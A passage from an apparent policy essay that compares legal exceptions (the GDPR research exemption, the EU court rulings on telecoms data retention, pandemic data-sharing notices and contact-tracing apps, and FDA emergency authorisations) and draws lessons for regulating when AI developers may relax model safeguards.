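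Privacy groups opposed the new definition. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, described it as an attempt to expand what counts as research. EDRi welcomed its removal from an early draft by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) had counted the definition among changes to the core structure of the GDPR. Wyber, who writes for a group representing researchers and libraries, replied that without a definition, regulators and courts must decide case by case what counts as research. He is right that this leaves honest researchers uncertain. But a definition without tests of method or independence would also give certainty to companies that want the exemption for product development.

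The Council moved closer to the EDPB's position. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, listed method, ethics, transparency and verifiability in a preamble paragraph as elements that controllers can take into account. It added that research should be independent and that the controller should assess and substantiate its own claim in each case. A group of member states led by Germany then asked for more time, according to the trade association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. The Council agreed on its position on 21 October 2026.

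Wyber reports that Parliament's two lead negotiators first left the Commission's definition of research largely intact and later tabled opposing versions. Aura Salla's version follows the OECD's model for research and development. Marina Kaljurand's version limits research to independent work in the public interest and drops the sentence on commercial interests. Some members want the law to confirm that training and testing AI can be research if they meet the general conditions, while others want to exclude AI development altogether. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, from late November, urged lawmakers to define research by its methods rather than its expected uses.

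White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that negotiations between the institutions have to wait for Parliament's position. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its talks because its largest political group was divided. The existing research rules therefore still apply.

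Under the Council of the EU's June draft, AI developers may not need to qualify as research to train models on personal data. They could rely on legitimate interests instead, where these outweigh the interests of the people concerned. The draft would also allow sensitive data that enters a training set by accident, as long as the developer had tried to keep it out and removed whatever it found. If removal would require re-engineering the model, the developer could leave the data in but would have to stop it from appearing in outputs. A weakness of this fallback is that developers qualify more easily when their models are harder to correct. The privacy group noyb's *AI* (2026) called the position that the Council adopted in October "digital expropriation" for the benefit of AI companies.

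### The Royal Free and DeepMind

A British case from before the GDPR shows how a controller can stretch a purpose in practice. In 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS hospital trust in London, agreed to give DeepMind, Google's AI company, partial records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury.

The Royal Free classed the transfer as direct care, for which British hospitals can usually rely on a patient's implied consent. But DeepMind was using the records to test the app's safety before doctors relied on it. The patients included people who had visited the emergency department for something unrelated and had no reason to expect a technology company to receive their records.

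In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. The trust had not told patients enough, and it had not shown that the tests needed so many records. The regulator did not fine the trust but had it sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an independent audit.

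The Royal Free did not rely on a research exemption. Research on identifiable records without consent would have required outside approval, but direct care did not. Strict conditions on one exemption therefore have limited use if a controller can choose another label with fewer checks.

If the trust called the same project research under the GDPR, it would not have to pass the compatibility test. It would still have to meet a condition for processing health data and apply Article 89's safeguards, and a regulator using the EDPB's factors would ask about ethical review and publication. Failing to inform patients and transferring so many records would probably still be breaches. After-the-fact review worked in this case, but the finding came almost two years after the agreement, and journalists had already exposed the scale of the transfer.

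### A standing exemption that users apply to themselves

The GDPR grades its exceptions by purpose and by the sensitivity of the data, with little regard for urgency. A ten-year study of a rare disease and a rushed study of an outbreak get the same research terms, although the public health exception mentions serious cross-border threats, which became important in the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers therefore have little reason to exaggerate an emergency, but they do have reason to describe ordinary product development as research.

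The research exemption also has no expiry date. This suits science because a study may follow patients for decades, and others may need to check its data later. Individual safeguards can still expire. In an example from the EDPB's guide, hospitals build a shared database using patients' broad consent to future studies in certain fields of medicine. An ethics committee reviews every project, and each consent lapses after five years. A similar limit could apply to an AI developer's permission to work without a safeguard, even if the exemption were permanent.

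The greatest weakness is that the controller is the first to judge whether its own work is research. In its guide, the EDPB advises the controller to assess the project against the six factors and document the result, but the controller doesn't normally have to notify a regulator that it is using the exemption. Regulators and courts can overrule it later, and a serious breach can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As in the model of urgency claims, though, a large penalty does little to deter misuse without a reasonable chance of being caught. There is no general register of research claims from which to estimate that chance.

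The exemptions for sensitive data are stricter because a legislature has to act before the controller can use them. An AI rule could divide decisions in the same way. Developers might classify their own work as safety research when the safeguards are relaxed only slightly and reversibly, provided they register the claim. Before they remove a safeguard against serious harm, someone else should decide whether the work qualifies.

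## Court rulings on national security and the grading of public aims

The GDPR defines its grades of public interest only vaguely, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has been more exact about phone and internet records. In a series of rulings on laws that make telecoms companies keep these records, the court has ranked national security above fighting serious crime, and fighting serious crime above fighting crime in general. It allows governments to intrude more deeply only for higher-ranked aims.

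The records, which lawyers call traffic and location data, show who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what was said. Over a few months they can reveal a person's illnesses, friendships and religion. They also include IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, which a provider can match to a customer.

### Building the ladder, 2014 to 2022

An EU directive of 2006 required providers to store communications records for everyone. The CJEU annulled it in 2014, but many countries kept similar laws of their own. In *Tele2* (2016), which concerned the Swedish and British laws, the CJEU held that governments may not order general retention to fight crime. They may order targeted retention, but only to fight serious crime (CJEU, *The Members States may not impose a general obligation to retain data*, 2016). They must limit the types of data, the means of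 communication, the people covered and the storage period to what is strictly necessary. Except in urgent cases, the police also need approval from a court or independent body before they see the records.

Several governments replied that terrorism was different, and the CJEU partly agreed in two judgments of 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned British rules under which telecoms companies passed bulk records to the intelligence agencies. The CJEU ruled this out even for national security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, which takes its name from a French digital rights group, it accepted that companies might have to keep everyone's records, on three conditions:

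- Trigger: the state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable.
- Duration: the order lasts no longer than strictly necessary. The government may extend it if the threat continues, but general retention must not become systematic.
- Review: a court or an independent body with binding powers can check that the threat exists and that the government is respecting the conditions.

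The government still makes the initial decision, because the review can come afterwards. But the CJEU defined national security fairly narrowly, as protection against activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population.

*Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022) concerned the distinction between the two highest-ranked public aims, national security and fighting serious crime. G.D., whom an Irish court had sentenced to life imprisonment for murder, objected to the use of retained phone records against him. In its judgment, the CJEU rejected an argument that particularly serious crime could count as a threat to national security, which it distinguished from the general and permanent risk that people will commit serious crimes. The CJEU's *The Court confirms that EU law precludes the general and indiscriminate retention*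 (2022) also reported that national judges may not keep an unlawful retention law in force for a transitional period.

The court also barred the police from using records kept for national security to investigate crime, since otherwise the ban on general retention for crime would have little effect. Records kept to fight serious crime may lawfully be used for national security, however, as the European Parliament briefing *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) explains. An equivalent rule for AI would stop an agency that received an unfiltered model for counter-terrorism from lending it to ordinary detectives.

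Germany had meanwhile tried to make general retention acceptable by requiring providers to keep traffic data for only ten weeks and location data for only four. In *SpaceNet* (September 2022), the CJEU held that data kept even this briefly could expose people's private lives, and that the short duration didn't make up for covering nearly everyone.

After a further ruling in 2024, the ladder looks like this:

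| Aim | Records a government may order providers to keep | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Everyone's traffic and location data | A serious threat, a limited but renewable period, and independent review |
| Serious crime | Traffic and location data for selected people or places; everyone's IP addresses | Objective criteria for the selection, and limited periods |
| Crime in general | Customers' identities; since 2024, everyone's IP addresses | Strict separation of IP addresses from other data |

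### How copyright infringement reached the ladder

The 2024 case *La Quadrature du Net II* concerned a French authority that collects the IP addresses of people who illegally share copyrighted works, asks internet providers to identify them, and sends them warnings. Before this case, the CJEU had treated the general retention of IP addresses as a serious intrusion that could be justified only by fighting serious crime or by a higher aim.

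On 30 April 2024 the EU Court of Justice held that governments may order internet providers to retain IP addresses to fight any crime, provided that nobody can use the addresses to draw precise conclusions about people's private lives. Providers must keep the addresses in "watertight" separation from other data. France's anti-piracy authority may usually match an address to a name without a judge's approval, but it needs independent approval before linking the same person to pirated works for a third time.

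La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) accused the CJEU of considerably weakening its earlier rulings and allowing mass access for petty purposes. Jongsma, in *The thorny issue of IP address retention and online copyright infringement*, was more favourable, noting that an IP address is often essential for identifying someone who breaks the law online and that the earlier rulings had seemed to make it largely unavailable.

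The CJEU kept its ranking of aims but reclassified the intrusion as less serious. If the separation works, this is a sensible way to reward a technical safeguard. But someone has to check the separation at every provider, and scholars cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal doubt that the CJEU took enough account of how authorities could combine data. Under a graded scale for AI safeguards, a developer could similarly avoid proving a greater need by persuading the regulator that removing a filter is a minor change.

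The conditions later led the Conseil d’État, France's highest administrative court, to order the government to revise its piracy decree because the decree allowed the third match without independent approval. Until the government does so, the authority may ask for a name in cases of less serious offences only if it can show that the provider stored the data as the CJEU requires.

### Whether national security lies outside EU law

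Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Several governments took this to mean that EU law does not apply at all when they act to protect national security. On that reading, the CJEU had no authority to set conditions for national security, the highest-ranked public aim.

They also had support from the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications, which does not cover state activities concerning security, and from a 2006 ruling in which the CJEU treated the transfer of air passengers' data to the United States as outside EU data protection law because it served public security.

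The CJEU answered that a government cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security. The same directive lists national security among the grounds on which governments may restrict the confidentiality of communications, which would be pointless if such restrictions were outside the directive. The retention laws also imposed duties on private companies, whose handling of data the directive regulates. As Advocate General, an independent adviser to the CJEU, Campos Sánchez-Bordona (2020) had proposed a similar boundary in *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona*, limiting the exclusion to what the state does itself, without requiring help from private parties. The directive therefore covers an order to a telecoms company to store records, but not an agency's tapping of a cable with its own equipment.

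The CJEU has the stronger argument about the directive. Its position on the Treaty is less secure, because "sole responsibility" could mean either that states decide how to protect themselves within EU law or that EU law does not apply. The boundary also gives governments some reason to use their own equipment instead of ordering companies to cooperate. But the CJEU's view has spread beyond phone records. According to the law firm Cobalt, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta relied on the retention rulings in a dispute over Estonia's refusal to allow certain telecoms equipment, and concluded that security matters do not fall outside EU law.

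Lawmakers can still write the governments' reading into particular laws, as they did with the AI Act's exclusion for national security. Member states would like a similar exclusion for data retention. Mildebrath and González Vidal warn that this would narrow when the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies, though the European Court of Human Rights could still review national laws, and the CJEU might be able to do so under the EU's rules on free movement.

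### France's yearly renewals

The French case shows how far the conditions for invoking national security, the highest-ranked aim, constrain a government that calls the threat lasting. The Conseil d'État ruled on France's data retention rules on 21 April 2021, after the CJEU had answered its questions. It refused to review whether the CJEU had exceeded its powers, but it found that the existing threat justified general retention, according to the Conseil d'État's *Connection data* (2021). The legal commentator Simon (2021) noted that the rules failed on a narrower point, because they did not require the threat to be re-examined regularly. EDRi's *France's highest court validates mass surveillance in the long term* called the outcome a "security Frexit".

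France then put a time limit on its data retention orders. The prime minister may order providers to keep certain connection data for a year. Each order lasts at most a year, but the prime minister may renew it while the conditions are met. The first order, the Premier ministre's *Décret no 2021-1363 du 20 octobre 2021 portant injonction* (2021), cited a "serious and current threat" to national security. A year later, the Première ministre's *Décret n° 2022-1327 du 17 octobre 2022 portant injonction* (2022) described the threat in the same words.

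Two people challenged the second order, and the Conseil d'État (2023) dismissed their case on 30 June 2023. In a commentary on the decision, Avril (2023) explained that the government need not identify a threat that differs in nature or intensity from the one it cited before. The government may also end an order early if the conditions no longer hold.

Berthélémy and Lund (2026) write in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention* that retention for national security had become "de facto permanent" in France and Denmark by November 2026. Both work for digital rights groups that oppose mass retention. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite a similar criticism by the scholar L. M. Landerer, who argues that France has made the exception into the rule, with the public prosecutor affirming a threat continuously since 1994.

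Renewal alone doesn't prove abuse. The CJEU expressly allowed extensions and gave terrorism as an example of a national security threat, and France has suffered serious attacks. Still, the time limit has done little to constrain the government. Each year the government must issue a public order, which opponents can challenge, but it can repeat last year's reason, and the tenth renewal needs no more support than the first. Under Ackerman's proposal, each renewal would be harder because it would need a larger majority. If an AI regulator set a one-year limit on running a model without a safeguard, the limit would probably need a similar feature, such as fresh evidence or a stricter reviewer at each renewal.

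### Safeguards at each stage of surveillance

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, put less weight on the aim in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021). Edward Snowden's leaks had revealed the bulk interception at issue, which covered international communications, including their content. The court accepted that states may intercept in bulk to protect national security or other essential national interests, without requiring the kind of acute threat the CJEU had demanded a few months earlier.

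The court looked at how the agencies worked. They collect communications, filter them with search terms, have analysts read some of the results, and finally store, use or share what they find. The intrusion grows with each stage, so the court required safeguards throughout. An independent body must authorise the interception at the outset, and the operation must be supervised while it runs and reviewed afterwards. British law fell short because a minister authorised the warrants, applications did not have to describe the categories of search terms, and terms linked to a particular person did not need prior internal approval.

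In the flood example, the CJEU would ask how bad the flood is before letting the ward open, while the Strasbourg court would focus on who patrols the corridors afterwards. A government has less reason to exaggerate a threat under the Strasbourg approach, since its powers don't depend on one. The drawback is that bulk surveillance can then be permanent. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque strongly objected in a dissent to accepting bulk surveillance in principle.

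The CJEU did not accept that good safeguards on access make up for collecting too much data. Berthélémy and Lund point out that the court treats keeping records as an intrusion in itself, whether or not anyone looks at them. This rule is safer where stored data might leak or a later government might misuse it. The comparable question for AI is whether making an unfiltered model is itself a risk, or only giving people access to it. If someone could steal the model, making it could be a risk even if nobody has used it yet.

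### Pressure to rebuild the ladder, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced that it would assess whether to update the EU's retention rules. It had suggested that a proposal could follow by mid-2026. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reported that by July the Commission had not published the assessment and at least one influential member state had reservations. Most governments said they wanted to stay within the CJEU's limits, but the 15 that answered a 2025 survey thought targeted retention was not enough. They preferred to vary the types of data and storage periods and add strict rules on access, which is closer to the Strasbourg approach. Germany's cabinet has adopted a bill that would make internet providers keep IP addresses for three months.

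Court rulings may also change how public aims are graded. On 3 September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the CJEU to extend its 2024 reasoning from IP addresses to all traffic and location data. According to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), governments could then order general retention for any purpose the directive allows, including fighting crime, if providers kept each category of data strictly separate throughout the storage period. The Belgian law in the case would still fail because it did not require this separation and let providers decide some of the data and storage periods.

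Szpunar complains that, in practice, the ladder forces providers to keep several overlapping sets of records, one for each aim, which raises the risk of leaks and misuse. Berthélémy and Lund reply that the complications come from the exceptions the CJEU has added since 2020, and that the rules can be simplified without weakening them. The European Data Protection Board had already warned that the reasoning about IP addresses could not justify keeping more revealing data. Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. If they follow it, what providers may store will depend much less on the aim and much more on the technical separation.

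### Claims that courts see late or not at all

These rulings are good evidence of which claims survive a determined challenge. Across a decade of cases, the CJEU repeatedly refused to let governments order the general retention of traffic and location data to fight even serious crime, and it accepted national security claims only with conditions. It did so after hearing from the governments. About 20 member states had explained their practical needs to the court in its most important retention cases, according to a French Senate report cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal.

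The cases are a poor sample of the claims governments make. Nobody could challenge the British bulk transfers until they became public in 2015, and the interception in *Big Brother Watch* came before the judges because of a leak. Claims that stay secret, or that nobody can afford to contest, produce no judgment. There is also no ruling when a government expects to lose and so never claims an exception.

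Even a clear ruling may change little in practice. Courts struck down two Belgian data retention laws after CJEU judgments, and Belgium adopted a third in 2022. That law targets places by criteria that, according to Berthélémy and Lund, cover almost the whole country. Belgium's Constitutional Court upheld the targeting rules in 2024 without referring them to the CJEU, so the CJEU has not examined whether the targeting is genuine.

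The judgments also do not establish that retention works. In *Škoberne v Slovenia* (2024), the Strasbourg court had "no doubt" that tracing communications could be very important to the police, but acknowledged that no empirical data had shown this. A 2020 study for the Commission found that law enforcement bodies could not reliably say how often such records had decided a case. Mildebrath and González Vidal describe a 2026 study of 11 member states that found lower crime rates, beginning at least a year after retention started. The effect seemed to come from people's belief that someone was watching them rather than from more arrests.

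## Case histories: pandemic rules on data and medical products

Courts review an exception only when someone contests it, often years after it began. The COVID-19 pandemic provides a fuller record, because governments relaxed many rules within a few weeks in early 2020 and have since ended most of those measures. Each measure has a trigger, a planned duration and an actual ending to compare.

### England's patient data notices

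Health bodies in England normally need a patient's consent, or special approval, to share identifiable records for anything beyond that patient's care. The Control of Patient Information (COPI) Regulations 2002 let the health secretary order such sharing by written notice to deal with an infectious disease. In March 2020 the health secretary used this power to make hospitals, GP practices, councils and national NHS bodies share records with organisations working on COVID-19.

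The first notices were due to lapse on 30 September 2020. The government extended them four times, to 31 March 2021, 30 September 2021, 31 March 2022 and 30 June 2022, so a measure initially set to last six months lasted 27 months. NHS R&D Forum's *Covid-19 COPI Notice Extended* (2022) announced the fourth extension to researchers.

The department that wanted the data only had to send another letter for each extension. The last general notice, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Coronavirus (COVID-19): notice under regulation 3(4)* (2022), would lapse automatically unless the health secretary sent a new one. It allowed sharing only for a "COVID-19 purpose", but its list of such purposes was explicitly incomplete and included any research and planning related to COVID-19. It also required organisations to record all the data they processed.

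NHS England's *Control of patient information (COPI) Notices* (2022) credited the notices with supporting both COVID-19 work at UK Biobank (a large medical research database) and a study of breathing support for patients.

Ending the notices took some work because so many organisations had come to rely on them. NHS England's *COPI Notice Exit Guidance* (2022) gave each organisation a series of questions to work through. An organisation that still needed the records had to find another legal basis, such as patient consent or approval under a different regulation, or stop using them. Research projects that found no other basis also had to delete all identifiable information, according to *COPI Notice extension*, a bulletin for researchers. Three weeks before the deadline, however, officials still had not settled which records organisations should keep for the public inquiry into the pandemic.

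The general power ended, but only after the bodies using it had found other ways to continue much of what they were doing. Pulse Today's *Pandemic changes to national data sharing of patient information to continue* reported that NHS Digital, which ran the health service's data systems, wanted to keep a pandemic arrangement that let GP practices see each other's patient records. The government also issued narrower notices to NHS England and to practices using either of two software suppliers. One expired on 31 October 2022, its successor expired on 30 April 2023, and another followed in May 2023.

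### Telehealth in the United States

American regulators relaxed enforcement of health privacy rules without changing the rules. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires doctors to protect patients' information, including during video appointments. From 17 March 2020, the Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the Act, stopped imposing penalties for breaches connected with telehealth, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Telehealth HIPAA Compliance Flexibilities Extended as the Public Health Emergency Ends* (2023). Doctors could use consumer versions of Zoom and Skype. They could also do without the contracts that normally bind technology suppliers to protect patient data, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *How will the end of HIPAA enforcement discretion affect covered entities*.

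The policy was to last as long as the national public health emergency, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) kept renewing for more than three years. It ended with the emergency on 11 May 2023. HHS (2023) then gave doctors until 9 August to move to compliant software.

HIPAA had stayed in force, so the government could restore the protection without a new law. The 90-day transition spared patients a sudden loss of appointments. The policy's weakness was that doctors did not have to tell the regulator they were relying on it, so it is hard to estimate how much it harmed privacy.

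### TraceTogether and the police

In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app and a wearable token that recorded which other users a person had been near. The government promised to use the data only to contain the virus, according to Bloomberg News' *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). But on 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state, told parliament that the Criminal Procedure Code let the police obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including data from TraceTogether (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*, 2021).

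Four days later, the government admitted that it had wrongly failed to state that the Code applied, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). The promise may have been sincere, but it had no legal force against an existing general police power.

Parliament passed a law in early February under an urgent procedure. The law overrode any other statute and limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Officials who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison or both. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) also set out a duty to stop collecting the data after the pandemic and delete it as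 soon as practicable.

In the debate on the bill, opposition members asked why Singapore had not followed Australia, which barred the police from using such data altogether. Others wanted to add offences such as molestation to the list. Tan's closing speech, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), refused both requests and called the list a difficult balance between public health and public safety. The police had by then asked for the data only once, after a murder in May 2020, and had learned nothing useful because the suspect did not have the app on his phone.

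TraceTogether did help with contact tracing, its original purpose. By February 2021 more than 80 per cent of the population had the app or the token, and the ministry reported that digital tools had cut the average tracing time from four days to less than one and a half. The government may have legislated so quickly when public trust was at risk because it had a working system to protect.

Singapore ended the system in stages. According to Gov.sg's *Exiting the Acute Phase of Pandemic*, in February 2023 the government stopped requiring infected people to submit their data and deleted past records, but kept users' registration details in case a dangerous new variant appeared. A minister did not formally determine that Singapore no longer needed the system until January 2024. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry*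 (2024), officials had deleted everything by 1 February except the data from the murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction. The technology site Techgoondu argued in *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) that outsiders should be able to check the deletion.

### COVIDSafe, the app with the strict law

Australia settled whether police could access data from its own app, COVIDSafe, within weeks of launching it in April 2020. At first the protection came from an order that the health minister could change or repeal at any time. A digest from the Parliament of Australia recorded that the Law Council of Australia objected to making criminal law this way. In May a statute replaced the order.

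The Parliament of Australia's *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* (2020) allowed only health officials to use data from the COVIDSafe app, and only to trace contacts. A user who tested positive had to agree before the app uploaded anything. Sarcevic reported in *Legislation passed to protect COVIDSafe app data* (2020) that misuse could bring five years in prison or a fine of A$63,000. The main exception for other agencies covered app data that they collected by accident along with other material, and they had to delete the app data once they noticed it.

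The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, audited the system throughout. Its last report, *Report under Part VIIIA of the Privacy Act 1988* (2022), found that state health authorities had generally protected the data, but it also identified 20 medium and 23 low privacy risks, among them authorities copying app data into their own records. A separate inspector checked six intelligence and security agencies and found no evidence that any had deliberately accessed the data.

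Reporting to parliament was less reliable. The health department had to publish a report on the app every six months. According to iTnews' *Govt forced to release overdue COVIDSafe report*, the first was overdue even though consultants had delivered a draft in December 2020.

The app itself failed. The *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023), from Australia's Department of Health and Aged Care, states that more than 7.9 million people registered but only 792 uploaded data after testing positive. A study in New South Wales found that over six months the app identified 17 close contacts whom human tracers had missed. The study also concluded that the app had created substantial extra work, according to Information Age's *Government kills failed $21m COVIDSafe app*.

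The statute had no fixed end date. The health minister had to determine when the app was no longer needed, and that determination took effect on 16 August 2022, after at least three months without an upload. The law then required the department to stop collecting data, withdraw the app, delete the records and tell users. The department finished deleting the records within seven weeks. The OAIC verified the deletion and criticised only the notice to users, which had not made clear that the app could no longer collect data. The legislation repealed itself on 16 November.

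Of the data measures, this one ended most cleanly, but it was also the easiest to end because hardly anyone had a use for the data. England's notices and Singapore's tokens had produced data that researchers, doctors or detectives wanted to keep.

### The EU Digital COVID Certificate

The European Union's certificate was a digital proof that a traveller had been vaccinated, had recently tested negative or had recovered from the virus. It let border officials see health information they would ordinarily have no reason to ask for. The regulation that created it in June 2021 prohibited them from keeping the information after the check.

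The regulation was set to expire on 30 June 2022. To extend it, the European Parliament and the member states had to pass an amending law, which they did once, for a year. The certificate lapsed on 30 June 2023.

The EU's rules on the COVID certificate expired on schedule, but the certificate's scope was harder to control. Many governments also required it in restaurants, gyms and workplaces under national laws that the EU's expiry date did not cover. The technology also remained in use, because the World Health Organization adopted it in 2023 as the basis for a global network of health certificates. An AI developer could likewise end an emergency permission on time and still keep the tools built under it.

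### Emergency authorisation of medical products

Medical regulators face a different problem, because an unsafe product can injure people before anyone has reviewed it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to show that a new product is safe and effective. Since 2004 it has been able to issue an emergency use authorisation, an exception that lowers this standard of proof.

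The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify such authorisations. The secretary did this for COVID-19 tests on 4 February 2020. The FDA then has to find that a product meets four conditions, which HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) lists:

1. The disease is serious or life-threatening.
2. On the available evidence, it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective".
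3. The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
4. No adequate, approved alternative is available.

The FDA attaches conditions to each authorisation. For example, a test maker must give doctors a fact sheet and report suspected false results. The authorisation ends when the secretary's declaration ends, which may be after the public health emergency is over. The FDA can also revoke it sooner.

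The lower standard requires much less paperwork. A manufacturer's request to authorise a test ran to between 100 and 200 pages, compared with about 2,000 for full approval, according to *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and programmes for Congress.

The procedure worked best for vaccines. The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020, three weeks after the companies applied and eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The FDA did not grant full approval until August 2021, when about 200 million people in the United States had already received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Many more people would have died if vaccination had waited for full approval.

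The statute required only that a product "may be effective", but the FDA asked for more from vaccine makers because they would be giving the product to healthy people, so a mistake would do more harm. It told them that it expected a large trial, an efficacy of at least 50 per cent and a median of two months' follow-up after the final dose. The threshold in the model of urgency claims supports this kind of grading.

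### Hydroxychloroquine

The FDA required much less evidence for hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug that had shown some effect against the virus in laboratory cells. On 28 March 2020 it authorised the drug for hospital patients who could not join a trial. *Translatability scoring in prospective and retrospective COVID drug development cases* quotes the FDA's acknowledgement that it was relying on "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data". On 24 April the agency warned of dangerous heart rhythm disturbances, and on 15 June, after 79 days, it revoked the authorisation.

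Use of the drug outside trials rose steeply in those months. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*, an analysis of randomised trials, cites 1,376 hospital patients in New York City in March and April, of whom 59 per cent received it. The authorisation can't be the whole cause. Doctors could already prescribe the drug because it was on the market for other diseases, and *Hydroxychloroquine and Chloroquine Prescribing Patterns by Provider Specialty* (Bull-Otterson, Gray and colleagues, 2020) dates the surge of national attention to early March.

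Evidence from large trials ended the authorisation, though it arrived amid considerable confusion. On 22 May, *The Lancet* published a study reporting more deaths among treated patients, but some of its authors retracted it on 5 June because they could not have the data independently audited. *COVID-19 therapeutics* reports that on the same day the investigators of RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that the drug did not reduce deaths in hospital patients and stopped enrolling people to receive it. The FDA revoked the authorisation ten days later.

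Defenders of emergency access consider it a reasonable gamble. *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* argues that doctors already knew the drug's side effects, that patients had no approved alternative and that wider access allowed researchers to collect data. The first two points have some merit. The third is weaker, because the decisive evidence came from a randomised trial in another country, and making a drug easily available outside trials can make patients less willing to join them. A regulator could avoid this problem by granting emergency access mainly through trials, which would also help show whether each use of the exception was justified.

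### Antibody tests without review

The FDA's other failure began on 16 March 2020, when it let manufacturers sell antibody tests without authorisation. These tests check the blood for signs of a past infection. Manufacturers had to validate their tests, notify the FDA and state on the test reports that the agency had not reviewed the tests. Only laboratories certified for complex work were supposed to use them.

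The FDA did this because antibody tests were not meant to diagnose a current infection, so a wrong result seemed less dangerous, and because researchers needed the tests to find out how far the virus had spread. *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, by Shah and Shuren, two senior FDA officials, described the policy as a deliberate trade of certainty for speed.

Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had notified the FDA, and by the end of April 164 had done so, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws in 2020's open-door policy for COVID-19 antibody tests*. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) counts more than 175 tests that eventually entered the market. Some sellers had previously sold scar lotion or "male enhancement powder". Some falsely claimed FDA approval, and the others gained credibility because the FDA listed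 them on its website.

Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests that the manufacturer advertised as 97 per cent specific, meaning that 97 of every 100 uninfected people would correctly test negative. The measured specificity was close to 20 per cent.

Suppose that 50 people in a town of 1,000 have had the virus, and that a test detects 90 per cent of them, or 45. If the test's specificity is 97 per cent, it also wrongly flags about 29 of the other 950 people, so about 61 per cent of positive results are correct. If its specificity is 20 per cent, it wrongly flags 760, and less than 6 per cent of positive results are correct. Someone who stopped taking precautions because of such a result would have almost no evidence that they had been infected.

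Political demand made the problem worse. On 31 March, 113 members of Congress urged the government to deploy antibody tests quickly so that people could prove their immunity and return to work, although scientists did not know how much protection antibodies gave. The administration promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy and required insurers to pay for them.

On 4 May the FDA tightened the policy, giving commercial manufacturers ten business days to request an authorisation and submit their data. The agency recommended that a test detect at least 90 per cent of past infections and have a specificity of at least 95 per cent. It also used results from the National Cancer Institute, which had begun testing the products independently. West and colleagues count 240 tests that the FDA later barred from distribution. The FDA also sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign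 firms on an import inspection list, according to Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with Covid-19 antibody tests*. The agency did not recall the tests already sold.

Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, who ran the FDA's work on devices and diagnostics, published their own account in 2021. *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021) reports that they called the March policy flawed and wrote that, knowing what they knew now, they would not have allowed the tests onto the market without review. They also proposed that government laboratories evaluate tests independently from the outset to speed up review. Officials are rarely this candid about failures they were responsible for, and their account makes this failure the best documented of those covered here.

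The March policy had a trigger, reporting and a kind of floor, since it barred home use, but no one checked a manufacturer's claim before the product went on sale. An AI regulator that accepted a developer's own safety tests in an emergency would run the same risk, and it could not seize a published model at the border as it could a physical product.

### The cost of strictness, and of leaving discretion open

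Strict rules had also done damage a few weeks earlier. On 4 February 2020 the FDA authorised a test for current infection made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. One component was faulty, so many laboratories could not use the test for weeks, and the FDA had authorised no other. On 24 February an association of public health laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use their own tests, and the FDA relented on 29 February.

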